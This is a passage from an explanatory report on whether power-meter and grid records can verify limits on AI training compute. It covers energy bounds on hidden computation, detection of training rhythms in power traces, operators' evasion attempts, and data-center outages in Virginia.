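That comparison runs into a much larger uncertainty, which lies in what the chips did with the energy. Wasil and colleagues expected that an accurate energy figure would yield a reasonable approximation of the computation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how far this holds when the operator is actively trying to deceive the verifier. They describe a chip's power as

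power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

where the overhead includes the power that an idle chip draws and the power used for cooling. A meter records only the sum. The same reading could come from a small number of costly operations or a large number of cheap ones.

A chip calculates by switching transistors, and each switch moves a little electric charge. The energy of an operation depends on how much charge moves and on the square of the voltage. Multiplying 32-bit numbers uses much more circuitry than multiplying 8-bit numbers, and in tests on Nvidia's A100 chip, the format of the numbers changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5. The values of the numbers changed it by a factor of 1.88, because few transistors switch when successive numbers have the same bits. Multiplying zeros takes especially little energy.

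Fetching numbers from more distant memory also takes energy. This made a difference of only 4 percent in these tests, in which the chip used each fetched number many times, but Kimpson and colleagues expect a larger effect in work that depends more on memory. Voltage rises with the chip's clock speed, and if the voltage varies by 10 percent either way, energy per operation varies by a factor of about 1.5. The researchers took this figure from the general physics of chips because they could not vary the clock speed.

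Across all the combinations they tried, the average energy per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule), a 25-fold spread. The example site used about 3.3 pJ per FLOP, including cooling and everything else.

### The hidden computation that a record cannot exclude

Kimpson and colleagues model an operator who declares some work and a verifier who asks whether the site could also have done other work. They assume that the meter is perfect and that the verifier can confirm by other means that the declared work ran in its declared number format. The verifier must then accept any energy total that the declared work could honestly have required. If the work needed less than the accepted total, the operator can use the remaining energy for other work.

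They call the largest amount of hidden computation that could fit β (beta) and express it as a share of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared format over the same period:

β(h) = min[s h + b, (1 − h) γ]

The table defines the symbols and gives their values for an A100 that uses 16-bit numbers for its declared work and 8-bit whole numbers for its hidden work.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
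|---|---|---|
| h | Declared computation as a share of the machine's full capacity in the declared format | The operator's choice |
| s | Range of energy per declared operation, divided by the lowest energy per hidden operation | (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 ≈ 2.14 |
| b | Range of overhead power, divided by the lowest energy per hidden operation times the chip's top speed in the declared format | 41.2 W / (0.51 pJ × 312 trillion per second) ≈ 0.26 |
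| γ (gamma) | Top speed in the hidden format divided by top speed in the declared format | 624 / 312 = 2 |

The term s h + b is the limit set by energy. It rises with h, because more declared work means more uncertainty about what that work should have cost. The term (1 − h) γ is the limit set by time, since hidden work can use only the part of the machine's time that declared work leaves free. Hidden work has to fit within both limits, so β is the smaller of the two. At h = 1 the declared work fills the machine and β is zero. The worst case for the verifier lies where the two limits are equal:

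h = (γ − b) / (s + γ) = (2 − 0.26) / (2.14 + 2) ≈ 0.42

β = γ (s + b) / (s + γ) = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) / (2.14 + 2) ≈ 1.16

Declared work at 42 percent of capacity might need 143 W less than the verifier has to allow for, and the uncertain overhead adds another 41 W, for a total of 184 W. At 0.51 pJ per operation, that could power about 361 trillion hidden operations a second, or 1.16 times the chip's top 16-bit speed of 312 trillion. This ratio, β, can exceed 1 because the chip handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. A verifier with only the energy total and the declared format could not rule out that the machine performed more hidden operations than it could have performed at full speed in the declared format.

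### How Kimpson and colleagues measured it

The values in the table come from short tests on a single A100, a generation older than the H100. Kimpson and colleagues read the energy from the chip's own counter, not from an external meter. The computing service they used did not let them fix the clock speed, so they could only record it.

To find the range for declared work, they ran matrix multiplications and divided the energy used by the number of operations, which follows from the size of the matrices. They tried 60 combinations of five number formats, six kinds of data and two memory arrangements. The 16-bit cases ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ per operation. For the overhead, they measured the idle chip in several states, from 62.9 W when cold to 96.2 W just after heavy work. To allow for error in the counter, they lowered the bottom of this range by 5 percent and raised the top by 5 percent,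 which gives the 41.2 W range.

Measuring the energy used by hidden work required a different test, because an idle chip draws power anyway and an extra operation uses less energy than the average one. The researchers ran a fixed block of declared work in a 10-second window, added increasing amounts of extra work and measured how much the total energy rose. For 8-bit multiplications of zeros, it rose by 0.53 pJ per operation, with a lower confidence limit of 0.51. The average for the same kind of operation was 0.786 pJ. Using the lower figure assumes that a cheater can do more hidden work with the same energy, which is the safe choice for a bound of this kind.

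The bound also assumes that declared work, overhead and hidden work can all use their minimum energy at once, and Kimpson and colleagues do not claim that a real chip can do this. To see how much hidden work an operator could actually do within the bound, they ran pairs of jobs on another A100. Both jobs in a pair did the same amount of declared work and used nearly the same energy, but one also did hidden work. The most hidden work they could get past the energy test was 41 percent of capacity, almost twice the declared amount of 21.6 percent, and it passed by a margin of less than 1 percent. The formula allows 72 percent at that level of declared work.

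The true worst case for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16. Even the lower figure is large, and it has been demonstrated, so an operator could exploit the ambiguity, at least on one chip for ten seconds.

The upper figure is probably too pessimistic for training runs, because multiplying zeros produces nothing useful. Kimpson and colleagues also argue that someone secretly training a frontier model would very likely use 16-bit numbers, and β falls to 0.66 if hidden work is restricted to that format. If they use the speeds their own software reached instead of Nvidia's published peaks, the original 1.16 falls to 0.91.

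Other simplifications favor the operator. The chip's clock speed hardly varied during the main tests, but a real operator could change it and so widen the range of energy per operation. A meter outside the building also records cooling and conversion losses, which add to the uncertain overhead. A site has thousands of chips, and the operator can divide the declared work among them as it likes. Kimpson and colleagues have no formula for that case, so any figure for a whole site is an extrapolation.

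### What more information would buy

The verifier could narrow the range by re-running the declared work on its own hardware and measuring the energy used. This would reduce β from 1.16 to 0.34 if the two sets of hardware differed by no more than 0.05 pJ per operation, a figure Kimpson and colleagues assumed. They found differences of only 2 to 3 percent among A100s of the same model, but did not compare different models or cooling systems. The verifier would also need to know the operator's clock speed, because the voltage depends on it. Without the clock speed, re-running the work leaves β at about 1, and Kimpson and colleagues know of no ready-to-use way to establish that speed.

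Their lowest figure for β, 0.059, requires two further assumptions about the operator's chips. The first is that the hidden work uses as much energy per operation as a real language model does. They ran a layer of Pythia-6.9B, a small language model, on ordinary text in 8-bit form and estimated that it used at least 2.53 pJ per operation, about five times the energy needed to multiply zeros. This assumption reduces β from 0.34 to 0.071. The second is that a chip busy for the whole period never has the low overhead of a cold one, which reduces β to 0.059. If the verifier could measure the overhead directly with a trusted on-site instrument, β would fall to 0.030. These figures hold only if all the conditions do, and other kinds of useful work might use less energy per operation than the layer they tested.

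A verifier working from last year's utility records would find it hard to get β down even to 0.34. The operator may still have the code and data needed to re-run the declared work, but the utility did not record the processors' clock speed. Unless the agreement had already required trustworthy clock records, β would stay close to 1 for a verifier who makes no assumptions about the hidden work.

Whether that is good enough depends on the ceiling. At full speed, the example's 100,000 H100s could perform 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. To rule out a hidden run of 10^27 FLOP in that period, a verifier would need β below 1.3. The limit would be 0.13 for 10^26, 0.013 for 10^25, and 0.0013 for 10^24. If the A100 results carried over to this site, even the pessimistic 1.16 would be enough for the highest ceiling and the conditional 0.059 would be enough for 10^26, but no figure Kimpson and colleagues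 report would be enough for 10^25. Over a full year the site could do about four times as much, so each ceiling would require a β about four times smaller.

Reading the meter every second instead of every quarter-hour would not change this result. In the model, energy per operation and overhead can vary freely from moment to moment, so only the total energy over the period limits the total computation. Kimpson and colleagues think a verifier could learn more from fast readings by accounting for how quickly real chips can change their power draw, but they have not worked out how much more.

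### What a site could have done and what it did

A low energy total is therefore much stronger evidence than a high one. Suppose a verifier knows that a site had only H100s and drew all its power through a meter, which recorded 1,000 MWh in a year. If the chips ran at peak speed whenever they drew power, at 1.3 kW each, they could have performed 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Even if the operator made them three times as efficient, they could have performed only about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, too little to complete a run of 10^25. The reasoning about an idle site thus also applies to a site that did a little work. It depends on an accurate list of chips, because a secret upgrade to newer hardware would raise the limit.

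A high energy total proves much less, because it does not show how the computation was divided or used. The 281 GWh in the example could have powered a single run of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which would break a ceiling of 10^26. It could also have powered 31 separate runs of 10^25 FLOP, all permitted under that ceiling, or three months of inference. A busy site with no large training run would not be unusual, since AI companies use many times as much computation on experiments, dead ends and unreleased models as on final training runs, according to Epoch AI. The shape of the power trace may help distinguish training from inference, but it does not establish the size of a run. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge in their work on detecting training that a verifier needs the energy total to establish that size.

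The energy total would be more useful combined with the operator's own records. In Scher and Thiergart's "compute accounting", the operator keeps a register of what its chips did, and the verifier checks entries until the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. The example site has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 7 million, so the verifier would have to account for nearly 97 percent of the chip-hours to rule one out. Meter readings could safely exclude only the hours when the site drew too little power to run its chips, and the verifier would need the operator's register to account for the rest.

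## Whether a power trace can show that training took place

A verifier who must rely on the operator's register for most of the chip-hours would want a sign of training in the electricity itself. The best candidate is the iteration cadence, which simulations suggest a suitable meter at the site's power input could detect quite reliably. Laboratory tests on single chips have also distinguished training from other work, though mostly by signals much faster than the cadence.

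### Where the rhythm comes from

At the end of each training iteration, the chips pool their results to update the model, and none can start the next iteration until the slowest has finished. In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), Choukse, Warrier and colleagues write from experience at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia that a chip can draw close to its maximum power while computing and close to its idle power while communicating. Because the chips wait for each other, their power draw rises and falls together.

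Synchronization makes power swings much larger at a large site. If 100,000 chips fluctuate in step, their total power swings 100,000 times as much as one chip's. If they fluctuate independently, most of the variation cancels, and the total typically swings only about 316 times as much as one chip's (the square root of 100,000). *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts the synchronized swing of 100,000 H100s at 66.7 MW, assuming that every chip falls from 700 W to about 100 W.

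Estimates of the depth and speed of the cycle vary widely. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, assume an average drop of 30 percent and a frequency between 0.5 and 1.5 hertz (Hz, cycles per second), partly because reports of grid disturbances had linked AI data centers to oscillations near 1 Hz. *EasyRider* (2026) gives drops of 80 to 95 percent every few seconds for large modern clusters. Choukse and colleagues describe swings ranging from one a second or faster to one every few tens of seconds, depending on job size, and *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) gives a range of 0.05 to 1 Hz. About once a second is therefore a reasonable central figure, but the cycle is probably several times slower in some training runs.

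Inference should lack this rhythm because the chips have no common update to wait for. A large service runs many copies of a model, and each copy works through its own requests. Even if one copy had a regular rhythm for a while, the others would be unlikely to share it.

### A simulated site and its meter

Companies treat power recordings from whole facilities as proprietary, so Kimpson and colleagues tested their method for detecting training on simulated recordings, using Ko and Zhu's model of training power. In their simulated data center, one large training run accounts for 90 percent of the peak AI load. Four small training runs share another 5 percent, and four fine-tuning runs, which adapt existing models to narrower tasks, share the rest. The comparison site has the same eight small jobs, but inference replaces the large training run. The verifier must therefore detect the large run's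 periodic power pattern among the weaker patterns of the small jobs.

Ko and Zhu did not model inference, so Kimpson and colleagues built their own model. Their model has a constant base load, random fluctuations between 0.1 and 4 Hz, and short pulses when the chips process prompts. They deliberately made the fluctuations large and simulated a single serving system rather than many independent ones whose variations would partly cancel. These choices probably make the test harder than a real site would be. However, the simulated inference has no rhythm of its own that could mislead a detector, which makes the test easier.

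They also made the iteration rate of the large training run drift. In a real run, an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow every iteration for tens of seconds to hours. A method that looks for a cycle at one fixed frequency could then miss it.

The simulated meter affects the signal in two ways. It averages power over a window, which shrinks a cycle to the following fraction of its true size:

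fraction remaining = |sin(π f τ) / (π f τ)|

Here f is the frequency of the cycle in hertz and τ (tau) is the length of the averaging window in seconds. For a 1 Hz cycle, a quarter-second window leaves 90 percent of the amplitude and a half-second window leaves 64 percent. A one-second window leaves nothing, because it covers exactly one complete cycle wherever it starts, so every reading is the same.

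The meter also takes readings only at intervals, and it needs more than two per cycle to trace the cycle properly. With fewer, it records a slower cycle that does not exist. For example, at one reading per second, a 0.9 Hz cycle looks like a 0.1 Hz cycle.

### Following a frequency that drifts

Kimpson and colleagues adapted their detector from methods for tracking faint tones in sonar and in searches for gravitational waves. It cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping 16-second pieces. For each piece, it calculates a spectrum, which shows how much of the variation in power occurs at each frequency. The spectrum covers the range from 0.3 to 1.7 Hz in 23 steps of 0.0625 Hz.

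The detector then compares the strength at each frequency with the median strength in the same piece. This prevents a general rise in activity from looking like a rhythm. Finally, it searches for the sequence of frequencies, one for each piece, with the highest score:

V = (1/N) × max [Σ L(k, j) − λ Σ |change in k|]

N is the number of pieces. L(k, j) is the logarithm of the strength at frequency step k in piece j, relative to the median. The second sum counts how many steps the sequence moves up or down between neighboring pieces, and λ (lambda), which Kimpson and colleagues set to 1, is the penalty for each step. A real cadence that drifts slowly gets a high score with few penalties. Random peaks are usually far apart, so the penalties for jumping between them cancel most of what they add to the score. The detector, which Kimpson and colleagues call the tracker, can quickly find the best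 of about 10^49 possible sequences by keeping only the best route to each frequency as it moves from one piece to the next.

Even a recording of pure inference has some best sequence, so the verifier needs a threshold. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1 percent of the simulated inference recordings exceed it. In their illustration, inference scores 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

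The tracker detected every training run when the cadence drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, 99 percent at 0.8 Hz and 96 percent at 1.5 Hz, the largest drift tested. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98 percent of runs with no drift but only 23 percent at 0.4 Hz. Each figure comes from 200 simulated training recordings and 200 without a large training run, so the 1 percent false-alarm rate reflects only two false alarms, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 3.6 percent.

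These results came from a meter that took 20 readings a second with no averaging. When Kimpson and colleagues tried slower meters, detection stayed near 100 percent down to two readings a second but fell to 33 percent at one. At 20 readings a second, averaging over half a second left detection at 94 percent, while averaging over one second reduced it to 32 percent. The minimum specification given earlier, two readings a second and an averaging window of half a second, is based on these results.

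A verifier buying a meter should probably ask for more than the minimum of two readings a second. That rate is too low to trace a cadence above 1 Hz directly, and the tracker succeeded there only because it found the false, slower cycle that such a cadence produces in the readings. Many instruments filter out fast variations before sampling to prevent such false cycles. A meter with this kind of filter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the tracker's whole range.

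### What the utility's records keep of the rhythm

A quarter-hour reading averages power over 900 seconds. For a cadence near 1 Hz, the formula gives at most 1/(900π), or about 1/2,800, of the oscillation's original size. In the 66.7 MW swing of 100,000 H100s, the part that repeats at the cadence itself rises and falls by 24.9 MW around the average, according to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters*. Averaging leaves at most 8.8 kW of that, which changes a quarter-hour reading of 32.5 MWh by no more than 2.2 kWh. ERCOT's accuracy limit of 0.15 percent allows a much larger error of 49 kWh in the same reading.

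A perfectly accurate meter would not help much either. With one reading every 900 seconds, a verifier cannot trace cycles shorter than half an hour, or about 1,800 iterations.

The table compares the records described earlier with the specification. The phasor units and disturbance recorders average over a small fraction of a second, well within the specification's limit.

| Record | Readings | Speed compared with two readings a second | Fast enough? |
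|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly bill | One a month | 5.2 million times too slow | No |
| Quarter-hour interval data | One every 900 seconds | 1,800 times too slow | No |
| Five-minute interval data | One every 300 seconds | 600 times too slow | No |
| Control-room telemetry | One every 4 seconds | 8 times too slow | No, except perhaps for very slow cadences |
| Phasor measurement unit | 30 a second | 15 times the minimum | Yes |
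| Dynamic disturbance recorder | 30 a second | 15 times the minimum | Yes, but it may save only three minutes |
| Fault recorder | 960 a second | 480 times the minimum | Yes, but it may save only one second |

Telemetry is the borderline case for detecting training. In the simulations, the tracker did no better than chance at the slowest rate, one reading every two seconds, because all the frequencies it searched were too high for such infrequent readings to capture. A verifier could instead look for the false, slower cycle that telemetry would record in place of the real one. But iterations vary slightly in length, which spreads a 1 Hz cadence over a band about 0.06 Hz wide in Kimpson and colleagues' model. Readings four seconds apart can capture only frequencies from 0 to 0.125 Hz, so the false cycle would spread across about half of that range.

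Training runs with very long iterations may be easier to detect. If an iteration takes ten seconds, readings four seconds apart are just frequent enough to trace the cycle, and averaging over four seconds would preserve 76 percent of its amplitude. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* includes iterations of that length in its range. However, Kimpson and colleagues did not search for cycles that slow, so there is no detection rate for them. They note that a verifier could extend the search to lower frequencies by using pieces of the trace longer than 16 seconds.

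The operator's own building records may be no better than telemetry. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta site with 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. The site collects power readings from its electrical equipment at most once every three seconds.

A phasor measurement unit easily meets the specification if it is on the data center's own connection or on a line that serves little else. Three minutes of data from a dynamic disturbance recorder would give the tracker 21 overlapping pieces instead of 36.

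Interval data might preserve slower signs of training. Training software regularly saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and power can fall while it does so. If a site drops from 130 MW to 20 MW for 30 seconds, its quarter-hour reading falls by 0.9 MWh, or nearly 3 percent, far more than the meter's error. But if the software saves a checkpoint in every quarter-hour, all the readings fall by the same amount and look like a slightly smaller steady load. An occasional dip could just as well come from a repair or a quiet spell in demand. Kimpson and colleagues' model has no such pauses, so their results do not show how useful these dips would be as evidence.

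### Why nobody can restore the rhythm later

Even better software could not recover the cadence from old interval data, because the readings do not contain it. The utility has one reading for each quarter of an hour, while a suitable meter would have taken 1,800 in that time. Many patterns of power add up to the same total, as in the earlier example of a swinging load and a steady one, so no calculation can determine from the total which pattern occurred.

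Collecting more quarter-hour totals does not recover the pattern within each quarter hour, because each total gives only the sum of the 1,800 readings it replaced, not their order. Software could fill in the missing readings with a typical training pattern or a typical inference pattern, but either would match the billed total, so the result would show only which pattern the programmer had assumed.

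The verifier can recover the rhythm of the power draw only if another instrument recorded it at the time. An agreement that relies on this rhythm therefore has to require fast recording from the start.

### Tests on real chips

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested real hardware, measuring much closer to the chip. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, and took 10 million readings a second in five-second recordings. Their 930 recordings cover 17 language models, each doing inference and three kinds of training, along with 25 other workloads such as leaving the chip idle.

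Gargiulo and Kulp then trained a classifier to sort the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work, using 30 features, most of them describing the frequencies present. It was 97 percent accurate on language models that were not in its training data. It recognized training mainly by the drop in power when the chip updates the model's internal numbers, a step that depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic. They made sure every recording of training contained at least one complete update, but a random five seconds of a real run might not.

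Keeping only one reading in 256 reduced accuracy only slightly, but that still left about 39,000 readings a second, nearly 20,000 times the minimum for the facility meter. The probe also responds only to variations above 34 Hz, so it does not directly record a rise and fall that takes a second. The 97 percent figure is therefore very weak evidence of whether a facility meter could detect the iteration cadence.

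Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, taught a detector to recognize the declared work and flag everything else, instead of teaching it to recognize training. Scher and Thiergart had proposed this approach for verifiers with temporary access to the operator's hardware. Kimpson used the same type of probe and chip, with a small language model of 168 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The 62 runs produced 23.4 hours of recordings.

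The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating answers and idling. The detector examined five seconds at a time and flagged at least 99.9 percent of the periods with training, although it had no examples of training to learn from. In a separate test, Kimpson hid training episodes of 5 seconds to 4 minutes within declared inference. The detector found all 188 episodes that he scored, usually within about three seconds.

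The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but 28 minutes of that time. It raised none during those 28 minutes of inference, which are too few to rule out a rate of six an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would be unmanageable, because a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an hour. A verifier would need a much lower rate, or a rule that combines evidence from many chips.

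The method also depends on good reference recordings. When Kimpson used only recordings of answer generation, the detector signaled an alarm for nearly all the time the chip was idle. A verifier would notice that mistake, but if the reference recordings included training, the detector could miss later training without raising any alarm on permitted work. A verifier can check for this by running some known training, though Kimpson found that a detector could pass such a check and still miss some hidden work.

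References can also go out of date. A small reference from a single day flagged 29 percent of the same kind of inference on other days. A verifier working from old records can't go back and make a better reference, so they would need to find periods in those records when the site was certainly doing only permitted work.

### From one board to a substation

Results from measurements at the chip do not carry over to the substation, because the power signal changes between the two. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), a review of research on data center loads, distinguishes four levels of measurement: the computing work itself, the rack or server, the main switchboard, and the grid connection. A chip can change its power within microseconds, but its power supply adjusts more slowly. According to the review, the fastest changes at the facility level therefore take about 50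 milliseconds. Most of the fast detail that Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier could use would be lost before reaching the revenue meter.

The substation meter also measures the combined power draw of thousands of chips and everything else on the site. Fast variations that differ from chip to chip largely cancel in the total, while cooling and other jobs add more variation. No probe in Kimpson's experiments measured more than one chip.

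The iteration cadence is slow enough to pass through the power supplies, and it should be clearest where many chips work together. On a single A100, Kimpson and colleagues found that it changed a draw of about 370 W by only a few watts, or 0.4 percent, because a lone chip has no others to wait for. Failing to detect the cadence on one chip would therefore not show that the method fails at a large site. The method still needs to be tested on many chips during a real training run, with an external meter on their common supply. Kimpson and colleagues say they plan such a study but do not yet have the equipment.

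Power smoothing may make training harder to detect at real sites. Ardestani and colleagues used software to even out the power draw at Meta's cluster, since large swings can damage equipment and disturb the grid. They report that the pulses from training disappeared from the cluster's power trace, while performance fell by less than 3 percent. Batteries can have a similar effect. A tracker might still find a faint remnant of the pulses, but Kimpson and colleagues had no real smoothed recording to test. If smoothing becomes common, a power trace without pulses will be weak evidence that no training took place, even when the operator has nothing to hide.

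### Operators who hide and honest sites that look guilty

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated operators who know how the tracker works and try to evade it. Most of the eight strategies they tested failed. In 43 of 46 settings, the tracker still detected training in at least 95 percent of five-minute recordings.

The strongest strategy Kimpson and colleagues found hid 73 percent of the five-minute recordings. But a training run lasts much longer than five minutes, so they combined a day's 288 recordings into a single test, designed to keep the chance of a false alarm at 0.1 percent however long the verifier watches. After a day, the test still missed 13 percent of the hidden runs. Watching longer would not help much, because nearly all of these runs looked so much like permitted work that the evidence did not build up.

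With this strategy, training a model with 30 million parameters to the same result took 93 percent more computation, or 81 percent more after adjusting the training settings. If the 93 percent increase also held for a large model, a run that took 70 hours at the site with 100,000 H100s would take about 135 hours. But Kimpson and colleagues tested only one small model and one set of training text, so this estimate could be far off. An operator would need the extra computation only if the verifier had a fast meter, because there is no need to hide the cadence from someone who has only quarter-hour data.

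Gargiulo and Kulp found a similar pattern at the chip level. Their classifier identified at least 99 percent of training recordings under three of four attempts to disguise the training, and 48 to 88 percent under the fourth. An additional rule raised the detection rate under the fourth attempt to at least 98 percent. The four attempts reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent.

False alarms are a greater problem for the facility meter than these detection rates suggest. An honest site with 288 five-minute recordings a day would exceed the 1 percent threshold about three times daily, so a single detection should not lead to an accusation. The day-long test avoids this problem in the simulation. At a real site, though, something other than training could produce a regular rhythm day after day, and the test would count each repetition as further evidence of training.

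Kimpson and colleagues tested five loads that produce no trained model, including a repeating calculation unrelated to AI, inference requests that arrive at regular intervals, and a power controller that switches back and forth. Three versions of their classifier, which used more features than the tracker alone, labeled at least 97 percent of the recordings of each load as training. Similar loads could occur in practice. The A100's power controller produced a cycle between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz whenever its load varied, although the cycles from independent controllers should largely cancel out at a site with thousands of chips. Servers that only process prompts, or that work through a large batch of test questions overnight, might also draw power in a regular cycle.

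A verifier could list the harmless rhythms at each site, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments, but this would require access to the site's hardware. The list would also not help with permitted training. If an agreement allows runs below a certain size, the tracker will detect their rhythm too, without showing how large they are.

The inference model is probably the weakest part of the simulation. Ko and Zhu took their figures for training from published measurements and reported that the resulting profiles looked similar to public power traces, but Kimpson and colleagues' inference model has no such support. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, the true false-alarm rate could be well above 1 percent. A verifier would therefore have to set the threshold using recordings from the site itself when it was known to be running only permitted work.

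## What grid operators have observed at real data centers

Recordings from the grid connections of real AI sites could settle many doubts about simulated recordings, but few real ones are public. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* lists 19 published field records of how data centers and other large computing loads behaved, and none is confirmed to show a training run. One of the most useful public descriptions of how a large training run affects a site's power comes from the company that ran it.

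### Interruptions in Meta's training of Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that while Meta trained a model with 405 billion parameters, the site's power draw could change instantly by tens of megawatts. This happened when tens of thousands of chips all waited for a checkpoint or for each other's results, or when the whole job started or stopped. Meta published the size of these swings but no power trace, so a verifier can't test a detector on them.

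Meta also counted 466 interruptions to the job over 54 days, or one every 2.8 hours on average, of which 419 were unexpected. A single failed chip could force the whole job to restart. Even so, Meta says the job spent more than 90 percent of its time on useful training. If that was true of these 54 days, the interruptions took up less than 130 hours, or under 17 minutes each on average.

If a site draws 25 MW while a job runs and 5 MW while it is stopped, the utility's archive would contain a reading of 6.25 MWh for each quarter-hour in which the job runs without stopping.

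| Event | Effect on the most affected quarter-hour reading | Visible? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause for communication in every iteration | None, since every reading is lower by the same amount | No |
| 10-second wait for a checkpoint | 0.9% lower | Barely |
| 5-minute restart | 13–27% lower | Yes |
| 17-minute restart | 45–80% lower | Yes |
| Start or end of the run | Lasting change between 1.25 and 6.25 MWh | Yes |

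The ranges depend on whether the stop falls within one quarter-hour or spans two. Meta also found that training speed varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day, because midday heat affected the chips' clock speed. If power changed in proportion, the readings would shift by 50 to 100 kWh, which is more than the meter's error. But cooling equipment works harder at midday, which could easily hide or reverse the change.

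A large training run might therefore appear in ordinary interval data as a long plateau with several short dips a day. The dips could be better evidence of training than the plateau, because an inference service that loses one chip can usually keep running on the others. This is a conjecture that still needs testing on real meter readings. The dips would be easiest to see at a site with one dominant job, since other work would mask them.

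Engineers are making the notches smaller. Meta shortened both its restarts and its checkpoint pauses. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) shows that the power drawn by chips training a smaller model was steady except for sharp drops when the software saved a checkpoint. The team has since improved its checkpointing. NVIDIA has added controls to its GB200 chips that limit how fast power can rise, keep it above a set floor, and delay its fall when work stops. If a floor held the example site at 15 MW during restarts, a five-minute stop would lower the most affected reading by only 7 to 13 percent. That is still far more than the meter's error, but a verifier could more easily mistake it for ordinary variation.

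### When data centers in Virginia left the grid together

Grid operators have much better records of outages than of training. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia. Automatic switches at each end repeatedly tried to restore the line, and the failed arrestor caused six faults in 82 seconds. About 1,500 MW of data center load left the grid, according to *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the grid. Sources differ on how many data centers were involved. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* gives 60, and Blunt and Hiller (2026), in *A New Threat to Power Grids*, give about 70.

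These customers' own protection equipment, not the utility, switched them to backup power when the voltage fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal. Equipment at many data centers counts voltage dips and, after three within a minute, switches the site to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW of load left the grid at that point and did not return for hours.

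NERC's review of the event gives the start of each dip to the millisecond and durations as short as 42 milliseconds. It does not name the recorders used, but they were probably fault recorders or similar instruments, because control-room telemetry takes readings seconds apart and could not have supplied those figures.

Roughly 40 data centers switched to backup power in another event on 17 February 2025. PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and several other states, puts the drop in demand at about 1,500 MW, while NERC's chief engineer gave 1,800 MW, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*. The largest event so far came on 22 July 2026. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports that about 3,800 MW moved to backup power after a fault on another 230-kilovolt line. The first sites to leave the grid raised its voltage, and the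 high voltage caused more sites to leave.

PJM and Dominion, the local utility, presented their findings on this event together, but their figures differ slightly. PJM's trace shows its total load falling by 3,779 MW between 7:55:40 and 7:56:45. Dominion's preliminary timeline shows losses of 2,970 MW at 7:56:33 and 1,099 MW at 7:57:40, or 4,069 MW in total. Dominion's readings of its own load at 7:56 and 7:57 differ by 3,869 MW. The totals are close enough for most purposes, but if Dominion's times are right, about a quarter of the load had not yet dropped off when PJM's trace reached its marked low. A verifier matching fast records from two organizations should first check that their clocks agree.

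Quarter-hour data from a single site would show such an event well. Suppose a data center that draws 100 MW left the grid at 7:56:33 and returned exactly 30 minutes later, about as long as Dominion's customers took. Its successive readings would be 25, 19.3, 0, 5.8 and 25 MWh. Gaps like this may become rarer, because grid operators now want data centers to stay connected. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* reports that ERCOT's rule, in force since 1 August 2026, requires large electronic loads to regain at least 90 percent of their power within two seconds of a voltage dip. A two-second gap lowers a quarter-hour reading by only 0.2 percent.

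### A gap in the record does not mean the chips stopped

The computers in Virginia were on backup power, so they could keep working while the meter recorded almost nothing. A low reading is therefore weaker evidence that a site is idle, though only slightly weaker when the outage is short. If the earlier example site of 100,000 H100s spent three hours on generators, the grid meter would miss 390 MWh. At the conversion rate used earlier, that energy would support about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half the lowest proposed ceiling for a run.

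Even a faster recorder might not show whether the computing continued. *Data Center Load Reductions* (Albustami, Taha and colleagues, 2026) compares a site that moves a fifth of its equipment to backup power with one that keeps everything on the grid but cuts its computing by a fifth. In a simple model where the equipment draws constant power, the voltage and current at the grid connection are identical in both cases, so no analysis of those measurements alone can distinguish them.

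Measurements from the moment a data center's load drops can help show whether protection equipment disconnected it or its workload fell. Protection equipment removes current abruptly, whereas a change in workload first has to pass through the power supplies. A recorder's ability to detect this difference depends on its speed, its noise and the size of the drop. In detailed simulations of data centers, Albustami and colleagues also found a difference in the share of current that was reactive, meaning that it flowed back and forth without delivering energy. The reactive share was more than 99 percent of the small current left after a complete disconnection, and between 28 and 45 percent after a cut in workload. But it was 14 or 40 percent after partial disconnections, so it fails as a test in these harder cases.

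One proposal is to add data on the computing work itself, which would have to come from the data center's operator. The operator's event logs can also show that a site switched to backup power, but data centers do not yet have to share these logs with the utility.

### The recorders that NERC has asked for

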